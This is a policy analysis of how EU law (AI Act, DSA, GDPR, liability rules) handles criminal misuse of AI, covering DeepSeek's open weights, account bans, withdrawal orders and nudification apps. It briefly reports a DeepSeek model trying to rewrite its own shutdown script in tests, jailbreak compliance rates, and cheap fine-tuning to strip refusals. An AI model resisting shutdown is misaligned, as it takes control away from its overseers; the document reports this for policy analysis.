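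Companies could estimate what they miss if they compared their findings. Suppose one company finds 40 criminal networks, another finds 30, and ten appear on both lists. The first company knew about a third of the networks that the second one found, so it has probably found about a third of all of them:

estimated total = 40 × 30 ÷ 10 = 120

Together the companies have found 60 networks, which would leave another 60 undiscovered. This estimate is reliable only if the networks use both services and the companies find them independently. If the companies share tips, their lists overlap more and the estimate is too low. The companies do not publish lists that could be compared this way, but the AI Office could ask for them in confidence.

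Anthropic also reports that only one of the misuse cases, an attempt to copy a model, involved its most capable models. This may be because those models' stronger safeguards work, because fewer criminals had access to them, or because the company missed the ones who did.

### Whether EU law requires a report to the police

The AI Act does not require a company to report a criminal user to the police. Article 55 covers systemic risks and serious incidents, so a company that closes a fraudster's account and tells nobody can still comply.

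The new ban on tools for making intimate images fits the conduct in this case more closely. If a similar network appeared today, the provider of the image generator would have to correct the misuse after learning of it. A reseller who offered people in the EU a tool intended for making such images would break the ban directly. Neither rule requires the provider to tell the police who the reseller is.

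Article 18 of the Digital Services Act requires a hosting service to inform the police or judicial authorities promptly when it becomes aware of information that raises a suspicion of a crime involving a threat to someone's life or safety. The service must give the authorities of the member state concerned all the relevant information it has. If it can't tell which state is concerned, it can inform Europol or the authorities of the state where it is established or has its legal representative.

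It is uncertain whether a chatbot is a hosting service, which the DSA defines as one that stores information provided by its users at their request. ChatGPT fits the definition in that it keeps conversations and uploaded files so that users can return to them. But people mainly use it to generate answers, which users do not provide. The Commission's decision in August to apply the DSA's strictest rules to ChatGPT does not settle the question for chatbots in general, because those rules can apply both to online platforms, which are always hosting services, and to search engines, which need not be.

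The argument is weaker for a service like Azure OpenAI, which mostly receives requests from other companies' software and sends back results. If Microsoft keeps copies to detect abuse, it does so for its own purposes rather than at the user's request.

Even if a chatbot is a hosting service, most of the misuse described above would probably not trigger the duty. The DSA's preamble gives human trafficking, child sexual abuse and terrorism as examples of the crimes covered. Planning a stabbing would clearly qualify, but stealing API keys or writing investment scams normally would not. In the Cambodian case, the signs of trafficking could qualify even though the scams did not, but only if the crime, a suspect or a victim had a link to an EU country. Microsoft therefore probably had no duty under Article 18 to tell the Austrian or Danish police about Storm-2139.

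The Article 18 reporting duty also depends on what a company knows, and the DSA does not allow authorities to impose a general obligation to monitor users. A company that looks closely for dangerous users will therefore have more to report than one that barely looks. Clarifying that Article 18 covers chatbots would not remove this difference.

### Bans without a judge

An AI company can close an account without proving that anyone committed a crime, so it can act quickly but can also make mistakes. A security researcher who analyses malware may send much the same requests as a criminal. Wrongly banning the researcher does the company little harm, but the researcher may lose a tool they need for work.

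The DSA protects some users against this. Hosting services must usually explain why they have suspended an account for illegal content or a breach of their terms. Online platforms, except small ones, must also handle complaints free of charge and let users take disputes to an independent body. A chatbot user's rights therefore depend partly on how the chatbot is classified, which is unsettled and also affects the duty to inform the police. If the chatbot is only a hosting service, its users are entitled to reasons but not to the complaint system.

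Companies have a fair reason to keep their explanations short, since a detailed account of how they detected one fraudster would help the next. Anthropic responds to the demand for openness by publishing case studies, which it says can give governments and civil society a clearer view of emerging threats. But the company selects the cases, and if they cover only accounts it was right to ban, readers can't learn from them about mistaken bans. An outside auditor could check a random sample of bans in confidence.

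Microsoft's lawsuit was subject to more outside control than an ordinary ban, because a judge had to approve the seizure and the defendants could contest it. But a student in another country is unlikely to hire an American lawyer to fight the case, so the company's evidence may never face a serious challenge.

### What companies may share

Data protection law makes it easier for companies to share warnings about malware than warnings about people. The address of a fake banking site usually contains no personal data, so companies can share it fairly freely. Names, email addresses and many IP addresses are personal data under the GDPR, so a company needs a legal basis to share them.

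Under the GDPR, fraud prevention and network security are legitimate interests that can justify sharing such data. But private companies may process data about criminal offences only if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards. A permanent blacklist of suspected criminals, shared among all the large AI companies, would be hard to justify under these rules. It would also make a mistaken ban much worse, because the person could lose access to every major service at once.

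A recital of the GDPR treats reporting a possible crime to the police in an individual case as a legitimate interest. In July 2023, however, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a dispute between Meta and Germany's competition authority that a private company cannot, in principle, rely on an interest in sharing information with police to prevent or prosecute crime. The Court considered that interest unrelated to the company's business, but accepted that a legal obligation could justify the sharing.

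That case concerned Meta's large-scale processing of its users' data, so it probably does not prevent a company from reporting a specific crime, especially one against the company itself. Microsoft could argue that it was protecting its own service and customers. OpenAI has a weaker argument when a user defrauds strangers without harming the company. A clear duty to report defined serious crimes would remove much of this doubt, and the law could also limit which data companies hand over.

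### Where banned users go

A person banned from one service can open a new account or try a competitor. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an influence operation, probably Russian, that returned after an earlier disruption and used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform and that some operators use different AI models for different parts of their work.

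The companies accept that a single ban or seizure is rarely enough. OpenAI took steps to make it harder for the Cambodian network to return, and Microsoft wrote of Storm-2139 that "no disruption is complete in one day". In some of Microsoft's other cases, a court-appointed monitor has helped the company take down new infrastructure as it appeared.

Some evidence suggests that such persistence works. Microsoft estimates that fraudulent sign-ups fell by about 60% after it acted against Storm-1152, a Vietnam-based group that had created some 750 million fake Microsoft accounts. The estimate is the company's own and covers only its services, and some of the group's customers may have bought accounts elsewhere. But finding a new supplier takes time and money, and casual offenders may not bother.

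This advantage shrinks when the alternative is a model that anyone can download, because there is no account to ban.

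## DeepSeek: open weights and a provider outside the EU

The Chinese company DeepSeek says it releases the weights of all its models for free download under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute them. Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek* reported in April 2026 that DeepSeek's models were consistently among the most used on platforms that host open models, although many governments had banned their officials from using DeepSeek. The company also runs a chatbot and sells access to its models online.

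DeepSeek's chatbot sends its data to China, and the company has little in Europe that an authority could inspect or seize. Authorities also can't control the downloaded models through DeepSeek, because the company no longer controls them.

### The Italian order and what followed

On 28 January 2025, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked the two companies behind the DeepSeek chatbot how they handled personal data. They answered the next day that they had not entered the Italian market, had removed the app from Italian app stores, and were not subject to the GDPR.

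The Garante confirmed that the app was no longer in Apple's and Google's stores, but found that registered users could still log in through the website. It concluded that DeepSeek was clearly offering its service to people in Italy. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) ordered the companies to stop processing those people's data immediately. The reasons included the lack of a representative in the EU and the storage of data in China without the safeguards the GDPR requires.

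The procedure took two days, but the order still relied on DeepSeek to obey it. *DeepSeek sees new EU data scrutiny amid confusion over new privacy terms* (Hersey, 2025) reports that German data authorities began a joint investigation the following month, and that they too asked whether the company had a representative in the EU.

Berlin's authority then asked DeepSeek either to comply with the rules on sending data abroad or to leave the German market, and DeepSeek did neither. In June 2025 the authority therefore asked Apple and Google to consider removing the app (AlternativeTo, *Germany urges Apple and Google to remove DeepSeek from app stores*). It made the request through a notice under Article 16 of the DSA, which leaves the decision to the company that receives it. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) describes this approach as both promising and risky.

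Christakis and Raj report that South Korea secured DeepSeek's cooperation within ten weeks. DeepSeek had named a representative there, which may have helped by giving the Korean regulator more leverage than its European counterparts had, according to IAPP's *How DPAs are trying to keep up with AI advances*. Under pressure from the Greek authority, DeepSeek later appointed a Vienna firm, Prighter, as its EU representative for data protection (Pulse-Z's *Too much data, too little protection*). So the company responds to some pressure, although it first denied that EU law applied. Its privacy policy of February 2026 still names the Hangzhou company as responsible for users' data (DeepSeek, 2026).

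Christakis and Raj conclude that regulators slowed DeepSeek's growth in the West but not elsewhere. They also find that enforcement abroad has structural limits when a company does not prioritize access to the market.

### Why DeepSeek may not need a representative under the AI Act

Article 54 of the AI Act requires model providers based outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative in the EU before they supply a model there. The representative checks that the provider has drawn up its technical documentation, keeps a copy for ten years and answers the AI Office's questions. If the representative believes the provider is breaking the Act, it must end the arrangement and tell the Office why. The Office therefore has a contact and a set of documents in the EU, but the arrangement does not give it access to the provider's money.

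Mätzler, the founder of Prighter, which sells representative services, writes that the AI Office now expects providers to have a representative. But Article 54 exempts providers of open-source models unless the model poses systemic risk. DeepSeek has appointed a representative under the GDPR, but that does not settle whether it needs or has one under the AI Act.

Article 53(2) exempts a provider from documentation duties only if its licence lets people access, use, modify and distribute the model, and if it publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The reasoning is that outsiders can then study the model themselves. They still cannot see what it was trained on, so the copyright policy and the training summary remain compulsory.

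The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, because published weights do not show whether the developer tested for dangerous abilities or what it found. According to a recital of the Act, compliance may also be harder to ensure once an open model is released. The developer therefore has to meet its obligations before release.

DeepSeek's V3 model, from December 2024, probably falls on the lighter side of this line. The company reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, which gives:

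6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is about a third of the 10^25 threshold. *China's DeepSeek launches preview of new AI model* (Muller, 2026) dates V4 to April 2026. DeepSeek did not disclose the model's training compute at launch, according to Tech Jacks Solutions. According to the European Commission, a provider must notify it if a model poses systemic risk, but outsiders cannot check the provider's compute calculation without the figures. The Commission could also designate V4 as posing systemic risk based on its capabilities.

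The AI Office has been watching DeepSeek. MLex's *China’s DeepSeek faces EU AI Office regulatory scrutiny across range of risks* reports that an internal document lists concerns about the company, including misuse by malicious actors. The Commission has not said whether DeepSeek received one of the August information requests, and there is no public sign of a formal case against it under the AI Act.

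The duty to publish a training summary would be the simplest to enforce. In its August review, AIAL found none from DeepSeek. AIAL has since found 80 summaries in total (*GPAI Training Transparency*), so DeepSeek may have published one by now. DeepSeek's V4 model card describes the training data in general terms, such as publicly available information on the internet.

### When someone who modifies a model becomes its provider

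Anyone who downloads V3 can train it further. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat that person as the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly V3's total, the line is:

(3 × 10^24) ÷ 3 = 10^24 FLOP

If a criminal used 10^19 FLOP to train the model to stop refusing requests, that would be one hundred-thousandth of the 10^24 threshold. It is enough computation to process about 45 million tokens, or several hundred novels. An AI chip performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would take about seven hours to do this training and 79 years to reach the threshold.

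If the person cannot find out or estimate the original compute, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10^25 for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other. Even the lower threshold is more than 3,000 times the compute the criminal used. The Commission does not appear to have changed the one-third rule since, though it could do so without amending the Act.

The rule makes sense for ordinary businesses. Thousands of companies adapt open models to their own documents or customers, and few of them could describe how DeepSeek trained the original. Even a company above the compute threshold has to document only its own changes. But compute is a poor measure of how dangerous a change is, since removing a model's refusals takes very little of it.

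The criminal in the example therefore has no duties as a model provider. The prohibitions, however, depend on what a system is for, not on how much training it took. If someone fine-tunes an open image generator to undress people and offers it through a website, they supply a banned system, however small the fine-tune. Someone who uploads only the altered weights could argue that they have supplied a model, not a system. The Commission's final guidelines on the ban could settle this point.

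The European Union expects the original developer to correct misuse only as far as is reasonable given how it released the system, including as open source. The developer of an open image generator could fix the next version, but could not be expected to repair copies on other people's computers.

A fine-tune for writing scam messages or malware usually falls outside both sets of rules, which leaves it to the police.

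### What a withdrawal order could reach

*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesperson raised the possibility of ordering a model recall in September 2026, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents. OpenAI could carry out such an order by switching a model off on its own servers. DeepSeek could switch off its chatbot and delete its official downloads, but every copy already downloaded would still work.

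Authorities would have to approach whoever stores or runs the other copies.

| Where people use or get the model | Who can act | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's app | DeepSeek, Apple and Google | The website, unless DeepSeek closes it |
| A copy on a cloud service | The cloud company | Customers who move to another host |
| A model-sharing site | The site | Copies that people have downloaded or posted elsewhere |
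| A private computer | Police, once they have a suspect | Everyone they have not identified |

Cloud services are the most promising of these for dealing with criminals, because their customers have accounts and payment details. A European company that builds DeepSeek's model into its own product is also easy to find. In April 2025 Virkkunen told members of the European Parliament that adding such a model to a platform could bring the whole service under the DSA, according to MLex's *EU services integrating DeepSeek could be violating DSA’s freedom-of-expression rules* (2025).

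DeepSeek posts its weights on model-sharing sites such as Hugging Face. The Commission's guidelines treat the person who uploads a model, not the site, as its provider. As a hosting service, the site must act on notices under the DSA. The case for removal is fairly clear when a fine-tune's page advertises nudes of a named actress. It is less clear for a general model that criminals sometimes misuse, and removing that model would also affect its lawful users.

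Models removed from one site can reappear on another, as happened with Civitai, a site for image models. In 2025, researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute counted almost 35,000 downloadable models there that imitated identifiable people, 96% of them women. Users had downloaded these models nearly 15 million times, and making one could take as few as 20 photos. Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, while its payment company was pressing for changes. By July, the news outlet 404 Media had found about 5,000 of the removed models on Hugging Face, where users had uploaded saved copies. The ban made the models harder to find, but each new host had to remove them too.

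### Evidence of misuse

Criminals and spies use open models, but nobody knows how often. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency team described malware that it linked to a Russian military intelligence group. The malware sent instructions to Qwen, an open model from Alibaba, and received commands for searching the infected computer. It reached Qwen through Hugging Face, so the host could cut it off. No outside company could have done that if the attackers had run their own copy.

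DeepSeek's models have done badly in safety tests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found security risks in them, according to MLex's *DeepSeek models bring security, censorship risks, US CAISI analysis finds*. In tests the centre published in September 2025, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. The centre belongs to a government that sees DeepSeek as a rival, but the gap is too large to dismiss for that reason alone.

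In November 2026, the safety organisation Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of trials without the hosting provider's filters and in 12% with them (ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026)). The test concerned loss of control, not crime, but people who download a model also run it without the provider's filters that block criminal requests.

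Such tests measure what a model will do when asked, but a criminal still has to turn the answers into a working attack. Real misuse is harder to count for open models than for ChatGPT or Claude because no company sees the requests. The small number of documented cases is therefore weak evidence that open models are safe.

### DeepSeek's own conditions for release

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a policy under which it will approve hosted services and downloadable weights separately. According to ChinaTechNews, DeepSeek will turn off external filters when it tests each candidate for release for risks from cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In each area, it will compare the model with the strongest open model and the leading closed ones.

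DeepSeek can release a model weaker than the best open model under its standard procedure. If the new model matches or beats the best open one, DeepSeek must take steps to reduce the risk, consider a phased release and get approval from an ethics committee. If it matches the best closed models in any area, DeepSeek will publish the weights only with documented evidence of a safety margin below its "red lines", as TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains.

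This is a real change for a company known for giving its models away, and a downloadable model should be tested without filters. The policy's weak point is that its lowest tier depends on a comparison with other open models. Whenever any developer releases a more dangerous one, the tier expands and DeepSeek can release more without extra checks. The policy also relies on expert judgement instead of fixed limits, and DeepSeek has not promised to publish its full safety analyses. The four risks do not include sexual deepfakes.

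### Whether the rules should be stricter

The main argument for stricter rules is that a developer cannot take back open weights after releasing them. If researchers discover a dangerous ability a month later, OpenAI can add a filter or close accounts, while DeepSeek can only publish a warning and a better version. CSIS's *DeepSeek* reports that European officials also fear that developers will cut back on safety to keep up with cheaper rivals.

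Supporters of open models point out that outside researchers can examine them closely and that security teams can run them on their own computers. Local use also avoids the problem behind the Italian order, because a hospital that runs DeepSeek on its own servers does not have to send patients' data to China.

The economic case for open models has become stronger. Huxiu reports that the Estonian company Floxy cut its costs by about 92% when it moved to DeepSeek-V3. It also reports that US export controls briefly took an Anthropic model offline worldwide in June 2026, which alarmed European customers. A company that has already downloaded a model does not face this risk. Strict limits on open models could leave European firms dependent on a few American suppliers, which would benefit from the rules.

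The benefit of withholding a model's weights depends largely on what criminals can already get. Withholding one more image generator would hardly affect nudification apps, because good enough models have been public for years. Authorities would achieve more by acting against the websites and fine-tunes that put those models to illegal use. But if a model were the first to let unskilled people attack hospitals, delaying the release of its weights by even a few months could give defenders time to fix the weaknesses it exploits. The developer could offer the model as a hosted service during that time and release the weights later, if testing and experience supported it.

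Article 55 already lets the EU demand this kind of caution for the most capable models. It is weak in DeepSeek's case because the AI Office would have to establish that a model poses systemic risk, and get its developer in China to cooperate, before the weights are public.

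## How public and private enforcement fit together

Data protection authorities in several countries, as well as Apple and Google, had to deal with DeepSeek's chatbot, and none of them could resolve the case alone. Other attempts to control harmful uses of generative AI have also depended on several bodies. The table compares eight such attempts as they stood in early December 2026.

| Case | Operator | First to act | Main law | What they cut off | Time | Result so far |
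|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing training summaries | Known | Outside researchers | AI Act, Article 53 | Nothing | A year from the start of the duty to the first formal requests | OpenAI, Google and xAI published summaries; about 20 others were missing in August |
| Hugging Face breach | Known (OpenAI) | Hugging Face | AI Act, Article 55 | Nothing | Nearly five months | Questions, but no confirmed investigation |
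| Unmarked AI images | Mostly known | Outside researchers | AI Act, Article 50 | Nothing | Full duty since 2 December 2026 | 103 signatories on marking; no known fine |
| Grok on X | Known | X, under public pressure | DSA | Some image editing | About two weeks to X's main limits | Commission case open after ten months |
| Clothoff | Company name only | Italian data protection authority | GDPR | App store listings | Still online three months after the order | Survived on the web and Telegram |
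| Operation Cumberland | Hidden at first | Danish police | Criminal law | The operator, by arrest | Three months from his arrest to the raids | 273 suspects, 25 arrests |
| Storm-2139 | Hidden at first | Microsoft | US civil law | A central website | Two months from the lawsuit to the first names | Four named defendants; no known arrest |
| DeepSeek's chatbot | Known, in China | Italian data protection authority | GDPR | Downloads in Italy, by DeepSeek itself | Two days to an order | DeepSeek later named an EU representative |

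Knowing the operator's identity from the start has not guaranteed faster enforcement. Regulators knew from the first day who ran Grok, and since July they have known who ran the tests behind the Hugging Face breach, but both matters remain open. Danish police had to find a hidden operator and still identified hundreds of his customers.

The speed of enforcement depended more on whether the first party to act controlled something the operator needed. X could limit its own feature overnight, and Microsoft persuaded a judge to let it seize a website. The Commission has to gather evidence and let the company respond, which takes months even if the company cooperates. Italy quickly issued an order against DeepSeek, but the order depended on the company's cooperation.

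Private parties acted first in five of the eight cases. X and Microsoft could stop some of the harm themselves, while the outside researchers could only publish their findings. The AI Act was the main law in just three cases. All three were mainly about companies that regulators could find, and none of those companies had to withdraw a product. This is largely because the AI Office only gained its powers over models in August 2026 and the ban on nudification tools is three days old. Eight well-documented cases also can't show how often enforcement succeeds, since harm that nobody acts on leaves few records.

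### Seven steps and who can take them

Complete enforcement against a harmful service involves seven steps. They can overlap or come in a different order, as when Microsoft seized a website before it knew who was behind it.

| Step | Who can act | Main powers |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Victims, researchers, platforms, market surveillance authorities | Complaints under Article 85 of the AI Act; remote monitoring |
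| Identify | Market surveillance authorities, police | Demands for website ownership details; orders for customer records |
| Obtain a finding or order | Market surveillance authorities, the AI Office, courts | Withdrawal orders and fines under the AI Act |
| Cut off access and money | Market surveillance authorities, courts, intermediaries | Website restrictions; freezing of funds; companies' own terms |
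| Remove content | Hosts, platforms, search engines | Notices and orders under the DSA |
| Prosecute | Police and prosecutors | National criminal law |
| Compensate | Victims, consumer groups | Data protection, product liability and other civil law |

Market surveillance authorities have the broadest role. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* lists remote monitoring and access to a provider's documents, data sets and source code among their powers. Those powers depend on the provider responding to the authorities. The EU's Market Surveillance Regulation, which also covers products such as toys and machinery, adds powers that work better against anonymous sellers. Inspectors can buy a product under a false identity and take it apart to see how it works, and they can require businesses to reveal who owns a website.

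Under Article 14 of that regulation, an authority can restrict access to a website only as a last resort, when it has no other effective way to end a serious risk. It first demands that the operator remove the content or display a warning. If the operator ignores this, the authority can order internet companies to restrict access and ask third parties to help. Each member state decides whether its authority can do this alone or must go to court, so the same app could become unreachable within days in one country and weeks later in another.

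Article 9 of the DSA sets out what an order against illegal content must contain and requires the online service to report whether and when it complied. Article 10 does the same for orders to disclose information about a user. An authority's power to issue either kind of order must come from another EU or national law, because neither article grants it.

### An anonymous nudification app

Imagine a woman in Belgium whose colleague makes a fake nude of her with an app and posts it in a chat group. The app's website names no owner, uses a Dutch host and takes card payments. Its operator advertises on Facebook and also offers a version in an app store.

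She learns about the picture only because someone in the group tells her. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach of the AI Act can complain to a market surveillance authority. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool*, if she uses the AI Office's form by mistake, the Office can forward her complaint with her consent. Researchers may already have found the app. AlgorithmWatch's *Stop nudifying deepfakes* describes a search for undressing tools on five platforms, including X.

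The case first stalls when someone tries to find the operator. Under the DSA, adverts on online platforms must show who paid for them. But Shultz reports in *Who Gets Deepfaked?* that researchers found thousands of Facebook adverts for nudification apps that gave invented or unverifiable names for the payer. Adverts aimed at Singapore and Taiwan gave genuine details, mostly of businesses in Southeast Asia. Shultz concludes that either Meta chose not to comply properly in the EU or Singapore and Taiwan have more enforceable rules.

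The app store is a better source, because the DSA requires it to collect the names, addresses, identity documents and payment details of the businesses that sell through it. Since August 2026, prosecutors have also been able to use a European Production Order to get customer records from a host or domain registrar in another member state, normally within ten days. The order requires a criminal investigation, so a market surveillance authority cannot use it. These records may still lead only to a shell company, as in Clothoff's case.

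An authority can establish a breach by testing the app and saving its advertising, even if it doesn't know the operator's name. But the case stalls again in Belgium, which still lacked a proper enforcement framework in late November.

If the app is also available in Germany, the German authority could act instead. Under Article 79 of the AI Act, it can give the operator at most 15 working days to withdraw the app. If the operator does nothing, the authority restricts the app in Germany and notifies the Commission and the other member states. Unless the Commission or a member state objects within 30 days, all member states must take similar measures. The two periods add about seven weeks to the investigation, and Belgium would still need someone to carry out the measure there.

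The app store would probably remove the app once it received an official decision, and the Dutch host might do the same. The operator could then copy the website to a new host and address within hours. Stopping the payments is harder, and this is the third point where the case stalls. The Market Surveillance Regulation covers access to products and websites but gives authorities no clear power over payment companies. A payment company can close the account under its own terms, and Civitai banned models of real people after pressure of this kind. Otherwise, freezing the money usually requires a criminal case.

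The picture is still in the chat group. If the group uses end-to-end encryption, the messaging service cannot see the picture, and the woman has to rely on members to report or delete it. If her colleague also posted it on a public site, she can send that site a notice under the DSA. The EU's 2024 directive on violence against women also requires member states to let authorities order public sites to remove such pictures, but governments have until June 2027 to put this into national law.

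Belgian police can easily find the colleague, though they may never reach the operator. In Tech Policy Press' *How the AI Deepfake Boom Is Outpacing Europe's Safeguards*, the researcher Kolina Koltai says that in many cases the victim knows the perpetrator. Prosecutors could therefore punish the user while the app stays online. Whether they can do so here depends partly on national law, because the directive covers pictures made accessible to the public, and a small chat group may not count as public. An expert interviewed in Digital Freedom Fund's *Generative AI and Gender-Based Violence in Europe* criticises the directive more broadly for covering only specific categories of online violence.

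### Claims by victims and consumer groups

The woman's best chance of compensation is probably a claim against her colleague, who can be identified and has a salary from which to pay damages. She could also claim against the operator under Article 82 of the GDPR, which covers distress as well as financial loss. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that distress does not have to reach a minimum level of seriousness, although the claimant must prove it.

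Many claims together could cost an operator more than a fine. If 100 victims each won €5,000, a company with a turnover of €2 million would owe €500,000, while its maximum fine would be €140,000. But victims of a hidden operator would have nobody to collect from, so civil claims are more useful against companies such as xAI.

Consumer groups can bring some of these claims on behalf of many people. Article 110 of the AI Act adds the Act to the laws covered by the EU's directive on representative actions, which lets approved organisations ask a court to stop a practice or award compensation. *Compliance and Enforcement in the AIA through AI* (Micklitz and Sartor, 2024) counted 49 organisations on the list for cross-border cases, though the list was still incomplete.

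It is less certain that these actions cover people shown in fake nudes, since they never bought or used the app. The directive protects "consumers", but defines them broadly as people acting outside their trade or profession, and its preamble includes people whose personal data a company processes. A court could therefore accept a schoolgirl's claim more readily than that of a politician whose official portrait someone had altered.

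The new Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, offers these victims limited help. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they were not negligent, and it treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Anyone who suffers such harm can claim. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses.

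However, the directive covers only death, personal injury, damage to property and loss of data. Psychological harm counts as injury only if it is medically recognised. A woman who develops depression because of a fake nude might have a claim, but humiliation and loss of privacy alone are not enough. She would also have to argue that the app used to make the image was defective even though it did what it advertised. A court might agree because the product is illegal, but the directive is too new for anyone to know.

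If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the claimant can sue its importer or authorised representative, and sometimes the online platform that sold the product. The platform is liable only if it gave the impression that it supplied or controlled the product itself and failed to name a responsible business in the EU within a month. App stores normally display the developer's name, so few victims could sue them. The directive is better suited to other cases, such as injuries caused by a chatbot's bad advice.

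A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to sue over negligence. In some cases, courts would have presumed that a company's failure to follow the rules caused the harmful output. They could also have ordered providers of high-risk AI systems to disclose evidence. In February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

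The proposal would have done little for victims of nudification apps, because these apps are not high-risk systems under the Act and the picture is usually good evidence of what the app did. It could have done more for people harmed by a large company's chatbot, who may struggle to show which safeguard failed.

### Public authorities that start from private paperwork

Micklitz and Sartor describe a different kind of private enforcement, in which companies and private certifiers check AI systems before authorities get involved. Supervisors normally begin with the company's own documents and investigate further only if these are inadequate. Companies are closer to their products and can find problems earlier, but Micklitz and Sartor point out that companies need a strong reason to fix them without being told to.

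This arrangement can work for a bank or a large AI developer, which has records to inspect and a reputation to protect. The operator of a nudification app writes no documentation, so the authority must start with its own investigation. Victims, researchers and intermediaries then have to supply the information that would normally come from the company.

Micklitz and Sartor doubt that public authorities can do their part. They describe the Act's plan as inspired "more by wishful thinking than complex realities", because national authorities are often short of staff and expertise and do not cooperate well. They acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence, and some of what they cite dates from the early 1990s. The AI Act's national authorities have been slow to start, which gives their argument more recent support.

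They also criticise the EU for leaving national consumer agencies out of the Act's enforcement structure. A nudification app might break the ban and also trick its users into a subscription, so two authorities could investigate the same app separately. Governments can partly avoid this duplication. Latvia, for example, made its consumer protection agency the contact point for the AI Act.

Micklitz and Sartor propose that authorities use AI themselves. They describe Claudette, a system that detects unfair terms in contracts and privacy policies. Similar software could search websites and app stores for tools that offer to undress people, and inspectors would check the results. This would help most with detection, which is already one of the easier steps. It would not identify a website's owner or give an authority the power to restrict the site.

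### Which countries are ready

The Commission's list of national contact points covered eight member states, but three of them, Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain, were still waiting in April 2026 for final adoption of the national decision. Germany was not on the list, although Bundesnetzagentur's *Single Point of Contact* now describes the role in Germany.

Besides a contact point, the Act requires each state to have a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, which approves the bodies that certify high-risk systems. In June, nine states had named both, 12 had made some progress and six had named neither, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. Belgium, Austria and Croatia were still not ready in late November, well over a year after the deadline.

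The number of authorities is a poor measure of how well they work. Euronews reported in September 2025 that Ireland had named about 15. Having that many lets specialists in banking or medical devices supervise the AI they know best, but a victim may not know which authority to contact, and two authorities can both miss a case that lies between their remits.

The Commission can open infringement proceedings against a state that fails to name an authority. EUbusiness' *November 2026 EU infringements package* (2026) reports that the Commission sent letters to Bulgaria, Greece, Malta and Poland for failing to name the authorities required by the EU's deforestation law, almost three years after the deadline. At that pace, letters about the AI Act would follow in the middle of 2028. Proving that an existing authority has too few staff would be much harder than proving that a state has not named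 one, because the Act requires "adequate" resources without defining them.

### Nine malicious uses

The AI Act would leave large gaps even if every country were ready. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Risk without borders*, written before the new ban, tested the Act against nine malicious uses of AI. It found extensive coverage of only one, state surveillance and oppression, and partial coverage of disinformation, fake and abusive content, fraud, and cyberattacks. The remaining four had almost no direct coverage: biological and chemical weapons, AI agents deliberately given destructive goals, autonomous weapons, and the use of AI to concentrate power.

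The institute recognises that much of this was deliberate. Fraud and cyberattacks were already crimes, and the EU did not want to regulate them twice. But the institute objects that AI makes these crimes easier and more rewarding, so the threat of prosecution deters fewer people. It also criticises the Act for relying on "reasonably foreseeable" misuse, a phrase companies can interpret in their own favour. It cites as an example OpenAI's argument in court that using ChatGPT for self-harm was misuse for which the company was not responsible.

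The new ban fills one of the most serious gaps the institute identified, the lack of rules on tools for non-consensual intimate images and CSAM. But the category of fake and abusive content also includes cloned voices and blackmail, which the ban covers only if the material is sexual. That category would therefore still count as partly covered, and the ban leaves the other eight unchanged. The ban's test for general image generators also uses the phrase "reasonably foreseeable", so the same dispute over interpretation could recur.

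The institute's rating for biological and chemical weapons seems too low because the institute gives little weight to the Code of Practice, which requires developers of the most capable models to assess these risks. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) similarly finds that malicious misuse receives relatively little attention in the Act but that the Code requires extensive measures to prevent it. Only signatories with highly capable models have to take these measures.

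### Whether intermediaries should have to check their customers

Hidden operators still need app stores, payment companies, hosts and domain registrars, so Shultz and colleagues want the EU to give these intermediaries duties of their own. They suggest combining the Digital Fairness Act, a planned consumer protection law, with liability for "failure to prevent" harm. British law already makes a company liable if someone acting for it pays a bribe, unless the company had adequate procedures to prevent this. Under the proposal, a payment company would similarly be liable for serving a nudification app unless it had checked its customers properly.

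App stores have a financial reason not to examine such apps closely. Tech Policy Press cites an estimate by the Tech Transparency Project, a research group, that the apps have been downloaded 483 million times from Apple's store alone and have earned more than $122 million. If that is the total customers paid and the stores took their usual commission of 15% to 30%, the stores earned between $18 million and $37 million.

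Some evidence suggests that clear rules deter abuse. Shultz searched two dozen deepfake websites for the names of about 2,200 members of parliament in eight democracies. In preliminary results, politicians were less likely to appear if their country had an explicit law against sexual deepfakes. But the comparison involves only eight countries, which differ in many other ways, and it concerns laws against deepfakes rather than duties for intermediaries.

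The risk of overblocking differs greatly between intermediaries. An app store can remove one app, and a payment company can close one seller's account. A registrar can only switch off a whole domain, including its email and any lawful pages. Requiring companies to block addresses quickly can also block lawful services, as when Italy's anti-piracy system accidentally blocked part of Google Drive in October 2024. If an image generator has one illegal function, an order to disable that function should therefore come before switching off the domain.

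Companies that fear liability may also reject lawful customers. A payment company might refuse every business involving nudity, including artists and sex educators, because losing a few small customers costs less than a lawsuit. A "reasonable procedures" defence reduces this risk only if the law specifies which procedures are reasonable.

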